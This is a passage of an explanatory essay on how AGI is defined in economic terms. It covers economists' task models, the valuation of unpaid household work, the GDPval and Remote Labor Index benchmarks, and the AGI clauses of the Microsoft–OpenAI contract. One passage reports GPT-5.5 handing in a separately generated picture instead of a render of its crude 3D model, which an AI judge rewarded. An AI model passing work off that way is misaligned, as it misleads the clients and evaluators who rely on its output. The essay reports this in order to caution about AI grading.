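Restrepo's model contains an extreme version of this. Some kinds of work are "bottlenecks", which means the economy can't keep growing unless more of that work is done or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy and feeding people. Before AI systems can do such work, people with the right skills may earn high wages because they are scarce. Once AI systems can do everything those people do, that extra pay disappears, although the work is just as necessary.

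Unpaid work at home is the most difficult case for a measure based on wages. Economists count an unpaid activity as work if the household could hire somebody else to do it and get the same benefit. Cooking and childcare pass this test, but sleeping doesn't, because nobody can hire a person to sleep for them. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) traces the test to a 1934 book by the economist Margaret Reid, and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses nearly the same one.

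A large part of all work is unpaid. ONS valued unpaid household services in the UK at £1.7 trillion in 2023, equal to 61% of gross domestic product (GDP). GDP, the standard measure of an economy's output, leaves most of this work out. In the United States, according to BEA's *Expanded Indicators in U.S. Household Production Statistics*, household production in 2024 was 16% of an "extended" GDP that includes it, and 30% of everything people consumed.

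The British and American percentages aren't directly comparable because ONS divides by ordinary GDP, which leaves out unpaid work, while BEA divides by a total that includes it. Unpaid work makes up about 38% of the British total when it is added to GDP, still more than twice the American share.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how the two agencies price household work. *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* (Bridgman, 2026) details BEA's method, which multiplies hours of housework by market wages, then adds the value of using goods such as ovens and cars. ONS uses market prices for some services, such as taxi fares for transport and childminders' hourly rates for childcare. It also counts as childcare any time when somebody else would have to take over if the parent left, and parents are doing something else during much of that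 time.

This difference could decide whether a system counts as AGI. Imagine an AI system that outperforms people at 60% of the paid economy, measured by value, but can't do any unpaid household work. If unpaid work is 16% of the total, as in the American estimate, the system covers 60% of the other 84%, or just over 50% of the total. With the British share of 38%, it covers about 37%. (These figures are rough because GDP includes profits and rents as well as wages.) The same system could therefore barely meet the charter's definition under the American estimate but clearly fall short under the British one, partly because the British government values a drive to the shops as if it were a taxi ride.

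For government economists, at least, work can have economic value even if nobody pays for it. BEA's *Household Production Economic Statistics* describes the purpose of counting unpaid work as measuring "economic value outside the market economy". OpenAI could avoid the issue by saying that it meant only paid work, but "economically valuable" would then be an odd choice of words.

### How economists define AGI

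Some economists have recently built AGI into the task model. Korinek and Suh define AGI as the ability of AI systems to perform all the tasks humans can perform. They divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs for each one. Both people and machines can do tasks below a threshold, but only people can do tasks above it. The threshold rises over time as computers improve.

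The outcome depends on whether there is a hardest human task. If there is, the threshold eventually passes it and AI systems reach AGI. Wages then collapse, because people compete with machines at every task. If there are always harder tasks, AI systems never reach AGI, and wages can keep rising forever as long as enough difficult work is left.

Korinek and Suh simulate both possibilities. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period, and wages and output grow at about the pace of the past century. In their AGI scenarios, machines can do everything within either 20 years or 5. Output grows about ten times as fast as in the business-as-usual scenario, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.

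Wages can also fall well before AGI. If machines take over tasks faster than the economy builds more machines, the displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, and labor stops being scarce. In a fourth scenario, wages fall after a burst of automation but recover once investment catches up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarizes the scenarios, attributes the outcome mainly to the complexity of human tasks and the speed of AI progress.

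In Korinek and Suh's model, the point at which labor stops being scarce depends on how much capital the economy has. It could come when machines can do 30% of tasks or 80%. Half is not a special threshold in the model, which is awkward for a definition of AGI based on "most" work.

Restrepo's definition is closer to the charter's wording. He assumes that people and computers can both contribute to each kind of work, so the total amount done is

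$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where $L$ is human labor, $Q$ is the computing power devoted to the work, and $\alpha$ is how much computing power it takes to match one unit of human labor. If computers can't do the work at all, $\alpha$ is infinite. AGI arrives when $\alpha$ is finite for every kind of valuable work, including physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines.

Restrepo would call AI systems AGI if they could do every job at some finite cost, even if replacing one hairdresser took an entire data center. He thinks some work may never be worth automating, even when automating it is feasible. He calls work "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and he suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics as examples. In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work.

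Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated, but in the paper Restrepo only calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. He is more definite that the share of income going to workers falls toward zero, though they still earn something, because computing power keeps growing much faster than the population.

Restrepo finds that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it, while Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse. This apparent disagreement comes partly from their different starting points. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power, in which workers produce everything by themselves. He argues that workers as a group could always go back to producing that way, so AGI can't leave them worse off overall than they were in that economy. But workers today already benefit from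 machines that make their labor more productive, and they could lose that benefit. Thompson and colleagues similarly object that it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

They also suggest a looser definition of AGI, under which AI systems would only have to do some set of tasks that is sufficient for the economy to grow without limit. If the economy could keep growing on automated farms, factories and laboratories, it wouldn't matter that AI systems couldn't replace athletes. The set might contain most tasks or only a few, and in one of their mathematical examples a single task is enough.

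| Definition | How much work | How well | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than "humans" | Not stated |
| Korinek and Suh | All tasks that humans can perform | Able to perform them | Not part of the definition |
| Restrepo | All economically valuable work | Able to reproduce what people do | Any finite amount of computing |
| Thompson and colleagues | Enough tasks for output to grow without limit | Able to perform them | Any finite amount of computing |

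The economists' standard is lower than OpenAI's in one respect, since an AI system only has to be able to do the work, not do it better than people. Korinek and Suh, like Restrepo, set a higher standard in another, because they require all of the work rather than most of it. "All" is also easier to apply than "most" because it doesn't need weights. A system that can do everything meets the standard whether one counts tasks, hours or wages.

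Restrepo uses OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work" but doesn't cite the charter. Thompson and colleagues cite it in a footnote as "an alternative economic definition". The charter predates all of these economists' definitions of AGI by several years, so if the shared wording reflects borrowing, the economists borrowed it from OpenAI.

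## How has the charter definition been measured?

The closest thing to a test of the charter definition is GDPval, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems) that OpenAI released in 2025. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) point out in *GDPval* that a new technology can take years or decades to spread through an economy, so statistics on adoption and growth lag behind what it can do. To get an earlier signal, they tested whether AI models could do economically valuable work.

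Their paper doesn't mention AGI or the charter, but they had to settle several questions the charter leaves open, including which work to count and which people to compare the models with.

### How OpenAI built GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%). Together these make up about three quarters of the economy. Within each sector they ranked occupations by total pay, which is roughly the number of workers times the average wage, and kept up to five that were "predominantly digital". That left 44 occupations, whose workers earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

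To decide which occupations were digital, they had GPT-4o label each task listed in the O\*NET database as digital or not. They weighted the tasks by O\*NET's ratings of relevance, importance and frequency, and called an occupation digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total. Registered nurses and supervisors of police officers both met this threshold, so either those jobs involve a lot of paperwork or GPT-4o labeled too many tasks as digital.

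Choosing occupations by sector has some odd results. Concierges earn only $1.8 billion a year in total, but they are included because they had some of the highest total pay among digital occupations in real estate. An occupation in professional services could earn $100 billion and still be left out. OpenAI used pay to choose the occupations but not to weight them. Each has the same number of tasks, so concierges count as much towards the overall score as registered nurses, who earn about 180 times as much in total.

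The 44 occupations account for less than a third of total US wages, which are more than $10 trillion a year. Even a perfect score therefore wouldn't show that a model outperforms people at "most" work, measured by pay.

People who do these jobs wrote the tasks. They needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and the professional's finished response, such as a spreadsheet or a report. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison for the research group Epoch AI, describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a possible client. The price list is in a spreadsheet, but the quote also has to meet World Health Organization standards that the model is expected to find on the web.

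The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and each task takes a professional about seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of them, and the launch scores come from those 220.

Other professionals in the same occupation graded the work by reading the request and ranking the finished products without being told who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour. The blinding wasn't perfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

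At launch, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders judged its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 39%, and its older GPT-4o scored 12.5%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

These seem to be the latest official scores, since OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted. The testing company Artificial Analysis still runs its own version, *GDPval-AA v2.1*, which Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points. That score is an Elo rating, like those in chess, and comes from comparing models with one another, so it ranks the models but doesn't measure whether any of them is better than a professional.

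### What a "win or tie" shows

A score of 84.9% means that graders rated the model's work as better than or equal to the professional's in about 85% of comparisons, because ties count as wins. In February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 had won 50% and tied 21%, so their official scores were 74% and 71%. If a tie counted as half a win, the scores would be 67% and 60.5%, and the gap between the two models would more than double.

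Counting ties also means that a model equal to a professional would score above 50%. If graders couldn't separate the work of two equally good accountants a fifth of the time, each would score 60% against the other. The charter definition requires systems to "outperform" humans, so the share of outright wins is arguably the better measure. Brand and Burnham prefer to count wins and ties together, because on some tasks there may not be much room to improve on the professional's work.

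GDPval compares a model's work on each task with the work of only one professional, so a score of 85% can't show that the model is at the 85th percentile of professionals. Suppose a model wins 55% of its comparisons with accountants. If accountants differ a lot in ability but each is very consistent, the model is probably better than about 55% of them. But if they are all about equally good, and the quality of their work varies from one job to the next, the model could win 55% of the time by being slightly better on average than every accountant in the sample. To tell these cases apart, OpenAI would have needed many accountants to do the same tasks.

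The graders also often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 71% on a scale where a tie is halfway between a win and a loss. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-rate comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, those experts preferred the model in 23% of the new ratings.

The most common rating for losses in the same exercise was "acceptable but subpar", but about 3% of losses were catastrophic, which could mean insulting a customer or giving the wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so just under 2% of everything it produced was catastrophic. In a win rate, a wrong diagnosis and a slightly ugly slide each count as one loss, though many employers would care more about how severe the losses are than how many there are.

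Checking for such mistakes takes time, which has a large effect on how useful a model is. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time a professional needs to get a task done by asking a model first and redoing the work if it isn't good enough:

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

Here $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ is the time to review the result, $w$ is the share of results that are good enough, and $H$ is the time the task takes a professional without help. On average $H$ was 404 minutes and $R$ was 109. GPT-5 took four or five minutes and its $w$ was 0.39, so the total was about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professional, yet using it would have saved only about 11% of the professional's time. GPT-4o would have made the work slower, because reviewing its output took more time than the occasional good result saved. If 85% of results were good enough and nothing else changed,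 professionals would work about 2.3 times as fast.

GDPval also leaves out a lot of what professionals do. It has no manual work and no communication with other people, and three quarters of the tasks take eight hours or less. The requests contain all the context a model needs, whereas a large part of many jobs is finding out what the client or boss wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where in the files to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems, and GDPval probably tests autonomy less than any other part of that definition.

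### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built a benchmark from whole freelance projects. They hired 358 freelancers through the website Upwork and bought samples of their past work, for $41 each on average (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). After checking 550 projects, they kept 240, including some from outside Upwork. On average, the projects had taken people 28.9 hours and cost about $633, although half cost $200 or less. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations showing their features.

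An AI agent gets the client's brief and the files that came with it. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's.

When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about 6 of 240 projects. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%. Some failures were obvious, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. Measured by dollar value, Manus's rate was lower, at 1.2%, because it completed work worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991.

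Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. When nearly every project fails, however, evaluators could agree this often by chance. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work gets more complex.

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the improvement may come from giving the agents more time and better tools. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The new ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that critiqued their work before submission.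 These changes can't explain all of the improvement, though, because Claude Opus 4.5 also had more time and better software than the first agents and scored only about 4%.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, after adjusting it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The AI judge ranked the new models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human evaluators. One project shows how this could happen. The client wanted a bathroom redesign with a realistic picture of the result. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and produced the picture separately with an image generator, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file. The experiment is a reason to be careful with any benchmark of professional work that relies on AI grading.

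### Why the two tests disagree

OpenAI's models have improved on both tests, but from very different starting points. The Remote Labor Index scores here come from Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. A model's settings sometimes differed between the two tests.

| Model | GDPval (wins and ties) | Remote Labor Index (automation rate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
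| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 6.3% |

Later results have made the greater length of freelance projects a less convincing explanation than it was in February, when Brand and Burnham thought it was part of the reason. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and got worse as the tasks got longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped its projects by how long they had taken people, the agents did about as well on the long ones as on the short ones, or slightly better. The agents still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished some code in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

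The standard of judgment doesn't explain much either. Both tests compare the model's work with one professional's and count a tie as a success. The Remote Labor Index might even be easier to pass in one way, since its evaluators fail work only if a reasonable client would reject it, while a GDPval grader can prefer the professional's report even when the model's is usable.

The biggest difference is probably the kind of work. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, and the result is usually a document or a spreadsheet. Most projects in the Remote Labor Index involve design, video, audio or 3D models, partly because evaluators had to be able to judge the results in a web browser. That requirement ruled out some programming work that might have suited AI agents better. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often couldn't check their own work when that required looking at it closely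 or trying it out, as with a building plan or a video game. GPT-5 showed signs of the same weakness in GDPval, where 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors until OpenAI told it to convert its slides to images and inspect them.

If so, the two results are compatible. GPT-5.5 can be as good as most professionals at writing a self-contained report and still be very bad at animating earbuds. GDPval is the better guide to "most" in the charter definition, because many more people write reports than make animations. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing whole jobs, at least as freelancers do them. But it excludes work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, and Mazeika and colleagues say an agent with a perfect score might still be worse than people at those things.

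A more recent benchmark, GDPx, covers only part of the economy. In *GDPx*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or by O\*NET's list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models are worth their price, such as chip design, law and biology, so they leave out government, real estate and insurance. When they released the benchmark in November 2026, the best model scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken first place by the end of the month. Choosing tasks this way may well be sensible for comparing the best models, but it gives "economically valuable" a different meaning, because a model could get full marks on GDPx without being able to do most people's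 jobs.

### O\*NET's roots in psychology

GDPval depends on O\*NET, which psychologists helped create. The Department of Labor developed it in the 1990s to replace the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. O\*NET lists each occupation's tasks and rates how much the occupation requires of 52 abilities, including number facility, oral comprehension and manual dexterity.

The list of abilities comes largely from the American psychologist Edwin Fleishman. He co-edited the 1999 book about O\*NET's development and co-wrote its chapter on abilities.

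His taxonomy grew out of aptitude testing. In the 1950s Fleishman gave sets of coordination and dexterity tests to US Air Force trainees and analyzed the results with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying abilities that could explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on certain others. For mental abilities he relied heavily on similar studies by earlier psychologists. Louis Thurstone's "primary mental abilities" of 1938 included number, memory and perceptual speed, and all three are on O\*NET's list under much the same names. The older Dictionary also drew on testing, because its analysts rated jobs on aptitudes from the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service introduced in the 1940s.

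O\*NET's ability ratings, however, come from trained analysts, who read about an occupation and judge how important each ability is and how much of it the job needs. They don't test workers. The scales include examples to help the analysts. For written comprehension, understanding highway signs is near the bottom, an apartment lease is in the middle, and a manual for repairing missile guidance systems is near the top. A benchmark built on these ratings would have a list of abilities from psychometrics but no norm group, the sample of test-takers against which scores are compared.

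GDPval used O\*NET's task lists and the ratings of those tasks. It didn't use the ability ratings to choose its occupations or to score the models. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their 220 public tasks covered 25 of O\*NET's 35 skills and 26 of its 41 general work activities, but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks for the chosen occupations. O\*NET lists skills, work activities and tasks separately from abilities.

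GDPval uses O\*NET's ability ratings only to check whether its "digital" label makes sense, so the ratings don't affect its tasks or results. Patwardhan and colleagues compared the label with five scores that Acemoglu and Autor built from O\*NET in 2011 to describe how routine, mental or manual an occupation is. The score for nonroutine physical work includes manual dexterity and spatial orientation, which are both on Fleishman's list. As expected, occupations with more digital tasks scored lower on manual work.

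GDPval draws much more on labor economics. OpenAI broke occupations into tasks, weighted the tasks to decide which occupations were digital, ranked those occupations by total pay, and cited economists for parts of the method. But it did this seven years after publishing the charter, so GDPval is evidence of how OpenAI later chose to measure valuable work, and only weak evidence of where the definition came from. The Remote Labor Index lacks even GDPval's indirect connection to Fleishman. Mazeika and colleagues considered O\*NET's categories but found them better suited to long-term occupations than to freelance work, so they used Upwork's instead.

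## What did the Microsoft contract count as AGI?

In 2019, OpenAI put the charter's definition of AGI into a contract with Microsoft. Microsoft got rights to OpenAI's technology that could end if OpenAI built AGI, so billions of dollars could eventually depend on the definition. The companies revised the arrangement several times and apparently dropped it in 2026.

| Date | What counted as AGI | Who would decide | What Microsoft would lose |
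|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | The charter's wording, nearly unchanged | OpenAI's board | Access to OpenAI's technology |
| January 2023 | As reported, the charter's wording plus the ability to generate early investors' maximum profits | OpenAI's board, using a method that Microsoft approved | Exclusive rights, and perhaps access |
| October 2025 | Not disclosed | OpenAI, then an independent expert panel | Exclusive rights, a share of OpenAI's revenue, and some research secrets |
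| February 2026 | "The same", but still not disclosed | The same | The same |
| April 2026 | AGI no longer seems to matter | Nobody | Nothing |

### The 2019 contract

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI said publicly that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", according to Willison. The 36-page contract stayed secret until May 2026, when it became an exhibit in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Its definition of AGI, as techyes quotes it, is the same as the charter's except for one small change.

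The contract replaces the charter's "systems" with "a highly autonomous system". That rules out a large collection of narrow programs, which might have met the charter's definition. Otherwise the contract's definition is as vague as the charter's.

OpenAI's board would decide whether the company had built AGI, and could then cut off Microsoft's access, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. The original aim was to keep a potentially world-changing technology from going to a single profit-driven company. But the arrangement also let OpenAI decide a question in which it had a large financial interest.

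Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019 about rights that lasted only until AGI, The Information reports, because people in the industry thought of AGI as a fantasy. If AGI never arrived, the rights would not expire.

The risk grew as Microsoft came to rely on OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified at the trial that his company couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. GeekWire quotes him saying that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and wanted assured access to what the partnership produced. A declaration of AGI could have cut off Microsoft's access to technology it had chosen not to develop itself.

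### Return caps and the $92 billion target

To understand the 2023 profit condition, readers need to know how OpenAI paid its investors. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit company with a return cap, the most profit each investor could receive. Once all investors had received their maximum, the remaining profits would go to the company's non-profit parent.

The University of Michigan, for example, invested $20 million and could expect up to $2 billion, according to Ground News' *Michigan’s $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*. Microsoft negotiated a separate cap for each of its three main investments. The amounts appear in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's case:

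| Investment | Amount | Return cap | Cap as a multiple of the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | About 7 |

The multiples fell over time, presumably because OpenAI looked less likely to fail.

The total matches the $92 billion return in Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, which came out in court. *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) describes this return as a target, and Microsoft called it the "target redemption amount" in a January 2023 memo to its board (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). When Musk's lawyer remarked that the return was "not bad", Nadella told him to write down "zero" and "negative"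 as well, since Microsoft could have lost its money.

The target was thus the sum of three ceilings that the companies had negotiated over four years, and was not based on an estimate of what AGI would be worth. Microsoft was also far from reaching it. At the trial, Nadella put the total revenue from the OpenAI relationship at about $9.5 billion, according to Quartz (2026), roughly a tenth of the target even before subtracting costs.

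### What "Sufficient AGI" required

When Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the companies added a condition to their contract called "Sufficient AGI". The common summary, that they defined AGI as $100 billion in profit, is wrong in several ways.

As reported by The Decoder, OpenAI had to have systems capable of generating $100 billion in profits, but didn't have to earn the money. (The site's earlier article on "maximum returns" was less careful and described the systems as needing to generate it.) This difference greatly affects how soon the condition could be met. In late 2024, OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so earning $100 billion might have taken decades. But its board could in principle have forecast a new system's profits and found that it met the condition before the system had any customers.

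The profit condition also supplemented the charter's definition. The phrase "only when", in the report that Willison quotes, makes the ability to generate the profits necessary but not sufficient. Later accounts leave open whether the board could still have ended some of Microsoft's rights under the 2019 wording alone. But it would be odd if Microsoft had invested ten times as much as in 2019 and accepted an easier way for OpenAI to end its rights.

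The $100 billion threshold came from what early investors were owed, not from a price someone had put on intelligence. Microsoft's caps alone added up to $92 billion, so the threshold was mostly the amount needed to pay Microsoft in full.

It is less certain which investors counted. According to Luciano-Adams, David Schizer, a tax law expert testifying for Musk, said OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay all its investors. If the condition had included all investors, the threshold would have been nearly three times the usual figure.

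According to the best account, The Information's 2025 reporting as summarized by The Decoder, OpenAI's board would decide whether the company had achieved AGI, but Microsoft had to approve the method. Microsoft had no reported veto over the result, though control over the method might have been almost as useful. Forecasting a system's profits requires assumptions about the period, market share, price and cost of computing, and Microsoft could have refused any method whose assumptions made a finding of AGI likely.

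Microsoft also had some influence over who sat on the board. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman and then reinstated him within days, and most of the members who had voted to remove him resigned. Luciano-Adams reports that Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some proposed replacements and approved others. Microsoft therefore had some reason to trust the board, even though it was still formally OpenAI's.

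Accounts also differ about what Microsoft would have lost. The Decoder says its exclusive rights would have ended, while The Information later reported a risk that OpenAI could cut off its access altogether. But a source had told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get all of OpenAI's technology until 2030, whether or not it was AGI, and Musk's lawyer said at the trial that the 2023 terms gave Microsoft access to AGI. Perhaps Microsoft would have lost only exclusivity and kept access, but that conflicts with The Information's later reporting.

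### A threshold that rises by itself

Microsoft's return cap was due to grow by 20% a year from January 2025. If the AGI threshold was based on the returns investors were entitled to, it would have grown too, even if nobody's idea of intelligence had changed.

The sources disagree about which part of the cap would grow. According to the ruling on FindLaw, the increases applied to the $60 billion from 2023. Luciano-Adams describes them as applying to the whole $92 billion, along with adjustments for inflation. Leaving inflation aside, Microsoft's entitlement would have risen as follows:

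| After the increase in January of | If the whole $92 billion grows | If only the $60 billion grows |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $110 billion | $104 billion |
| 2026 | $132 billion | $118 billion |
| 2027 | $159 billion | $136 billion |
| 2028 | $191 billion | $156 billion |

After four increases, a system would have needed to be able to generate about $191 billion in profit on the first reading, or $156 billion on the second, to pay Microsoft alone. If the threshold were based on Microsoft's entitlement, a system that could generate $120 billion would have met it in 2025 but not in 2027, even if the system hadn't changed.

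Changes in the contract's threshold more or less reflect an interest rate. The charter's threshold can also move if "most" work is measured by wages, but that change at least reflects something about the economy.

If the condition covered everyone with a return cap, the threshold would likewise have risen each time OpenAI raised money from new investors. The reported limit to the "earliest" investors would have prevented this, but it is unclear how the contract defined them.

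In practice, the companies replaced the caps before most of these increases took place.

### The expert panel and the end of the clause

By mid-2025 the clause had become a bargaining chip. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit company, and Microsoft wanted to remove the clause. The Information reported, according to The Decoder, that Altman was suggesting AGI was within sight and that Nadella dismissed this as hype. One possible compromise was to replace AGI with "artificial superintelligence", which would have postponed the threshold.

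The technology site Windows Central reported claims that OpenAI might declare AGI early by releasing a coding agent that was better than an advanced human programmer. Such an agent probably would not have met the 2019 definition, because programming is a small part of all paid work. But OpenAI might still have gained something by threatening to declare AGI, even if it could not have defended the declaration.

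The companies reached a new agreement in October 2025, after nearly a year of negotiations that Fortune (2025) describes as the main obstacle to the restructuring. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it.

Microsoft now had much less to lose from a declaration of AGI. Under the terms that OpenAI published, it kept rights to models and products through 2032, even if some of them were AGI. A verified declaration would have ended its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue (20%, according to The Information), and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise have had until 2030. Microsoft would have kept its rights to the models' design and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which did not count as research methods. The new terms also let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself or with other partners,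 which the earlier contract had barred until 2030, according to The Wall Street Journal.

An outside panel was an improvement on letting OpenAI's board decide. However, The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that the companies didn't disclose the panel's criteria or members, and that OpenAI declined to give the publication details. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* argues that, without public standards or independent oversight, the companies with the most at stake would still decide.

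The choice of experts could have strongly affected the finding. OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue once the panel verified AGI, so it had a reason to want an early finding and Microsoft a late one. If the contract still used the charter's wording, experts who counted tasks might have accepted a system that experts who counted whole jobs would have rejected. Each company could then have argued for its own candidates without saying anything false about the system.

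It is also unclear what happened to the profit condition. The restructuring replaced Microsoft's capped profits with a stake of about 27%, then worth about $135 billion, with no cap on returns, so a threshold based on the most Microsoft could receive would no longer have made sense. The companies could have dropped the condition or fixed the threshold at an earlier amount, but they didn't say.

In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it has been achieved remained the same. They still didn't publish the definition, so people outside the companies learned only that it hadn't changed since October.

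Two months later, AGI apparently stopped affecting the contract. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total limit, which Ground News reports as $38 billion. Microsoft kept its license through 2032 but gave up exclusivity immediately, so there were no exclusive rights left for AGI to end. It also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The announcement covers only the main terms and doesn't mention AGI, but Brockman has since said that AGI no longer triggers anything in a contract.

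The public therefore saw the 2019 definition only after the companies had stopped using it. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the trial ended on 18 May with the dismissal of Musk's claims, including the one against Microsoft.

### Two hard cases for the profit threshold

Suppose OpenAI built a system that did nearly all office work better than people, and let anyone copy and run it for free. It would earn OpenAI nothing. Now suppose the company instead built a program that could only design one type of drug, and that the company held the patents and made $10 billion a year from the program for ten years.

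| Case | "AGI means earning $100 billion" | The charter's test | Able to generate $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant system given away free | Fails | Passes, if office work is most of the total | Depends on the method |
| Narrow product with a monopoly | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The common summary is wrong about both cases, because it would classify the drug program as AGI and exclude the system that can do almost any office job.

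The condition as reported handles the drug program better. If the system had to meet both the charter's definition and the profit condition, the charter's wording would rule the program out, however much money it made. The profit condition could then only delay a finding of AGI. But if Sufficient AGI alone could end Microsoft's exclusive rights, the drug program might have been enough.

The free system is harder to classify, because its "ability to generate" profits can be read two ways. It could have made large profits if OpenAI had sold it, but it arguably lost that ability once everyone had a copy and OpenAI could no longer charge much for it. The contract's method would have had to use one of these readings.

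Competition causes the same problem even if OpenAI isn't being generous, because profit depends on how hard a product is to copy as well as on how good it is. If a rival releases an equally good system a week after OpenAI does, customers can choose between them, and prices may fall until neither company makes much more than its costs. The expected profits might then be too low for either system to qualify as AGI, even though both are as capable as OpenAI's was when it had no rival.

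The reports give a total but no deadline, so whether a system counted as AGI could also have depended on how many years the forecast covered. A system that could make $5 billion a year would reach $100 billion in twenty years if it stayed competitive that long. But AI models have tended to become outdated quickly, and a system that lasted only two years would need to make $50 billion a year.

### Nadella's and Suleyman's tests

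Nadella proposed a much more demanding test. According to The Decoder, he argued that the real sign of AGI would be global GDP growing by 10% a year. World output is more than $100 trillion a year and has recently grown by about 3% a year. Growth of 10% would add around $7 trillion more in the first year than growth of 3%, about 70 times the reported profit threshold.

His test avoids some of the problems with using profit as a measure. If competition made AI cheap, OpenAI's profits would fall, but GDP could still grow because other businesses would produce more. One company with a lucrative monopoly on a narrow product also couldn't pass the test unless that product transformed most of the economy.

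But a 10% growth test measures the economy instead of an AI system. If growth reached 10%, the figure wouldn't show whether one system or a thousand were responsible. China's economy grew at close to that rate for three decades without advanced AI, although the world economy as a whole has never had similar growth. A system could also be better than people at all work and still fail the test for years because companies were slow to adopt it. Growth could later slow once every business had adopted AI, and it would be strange to conclude that the systems had stopped being AGI.

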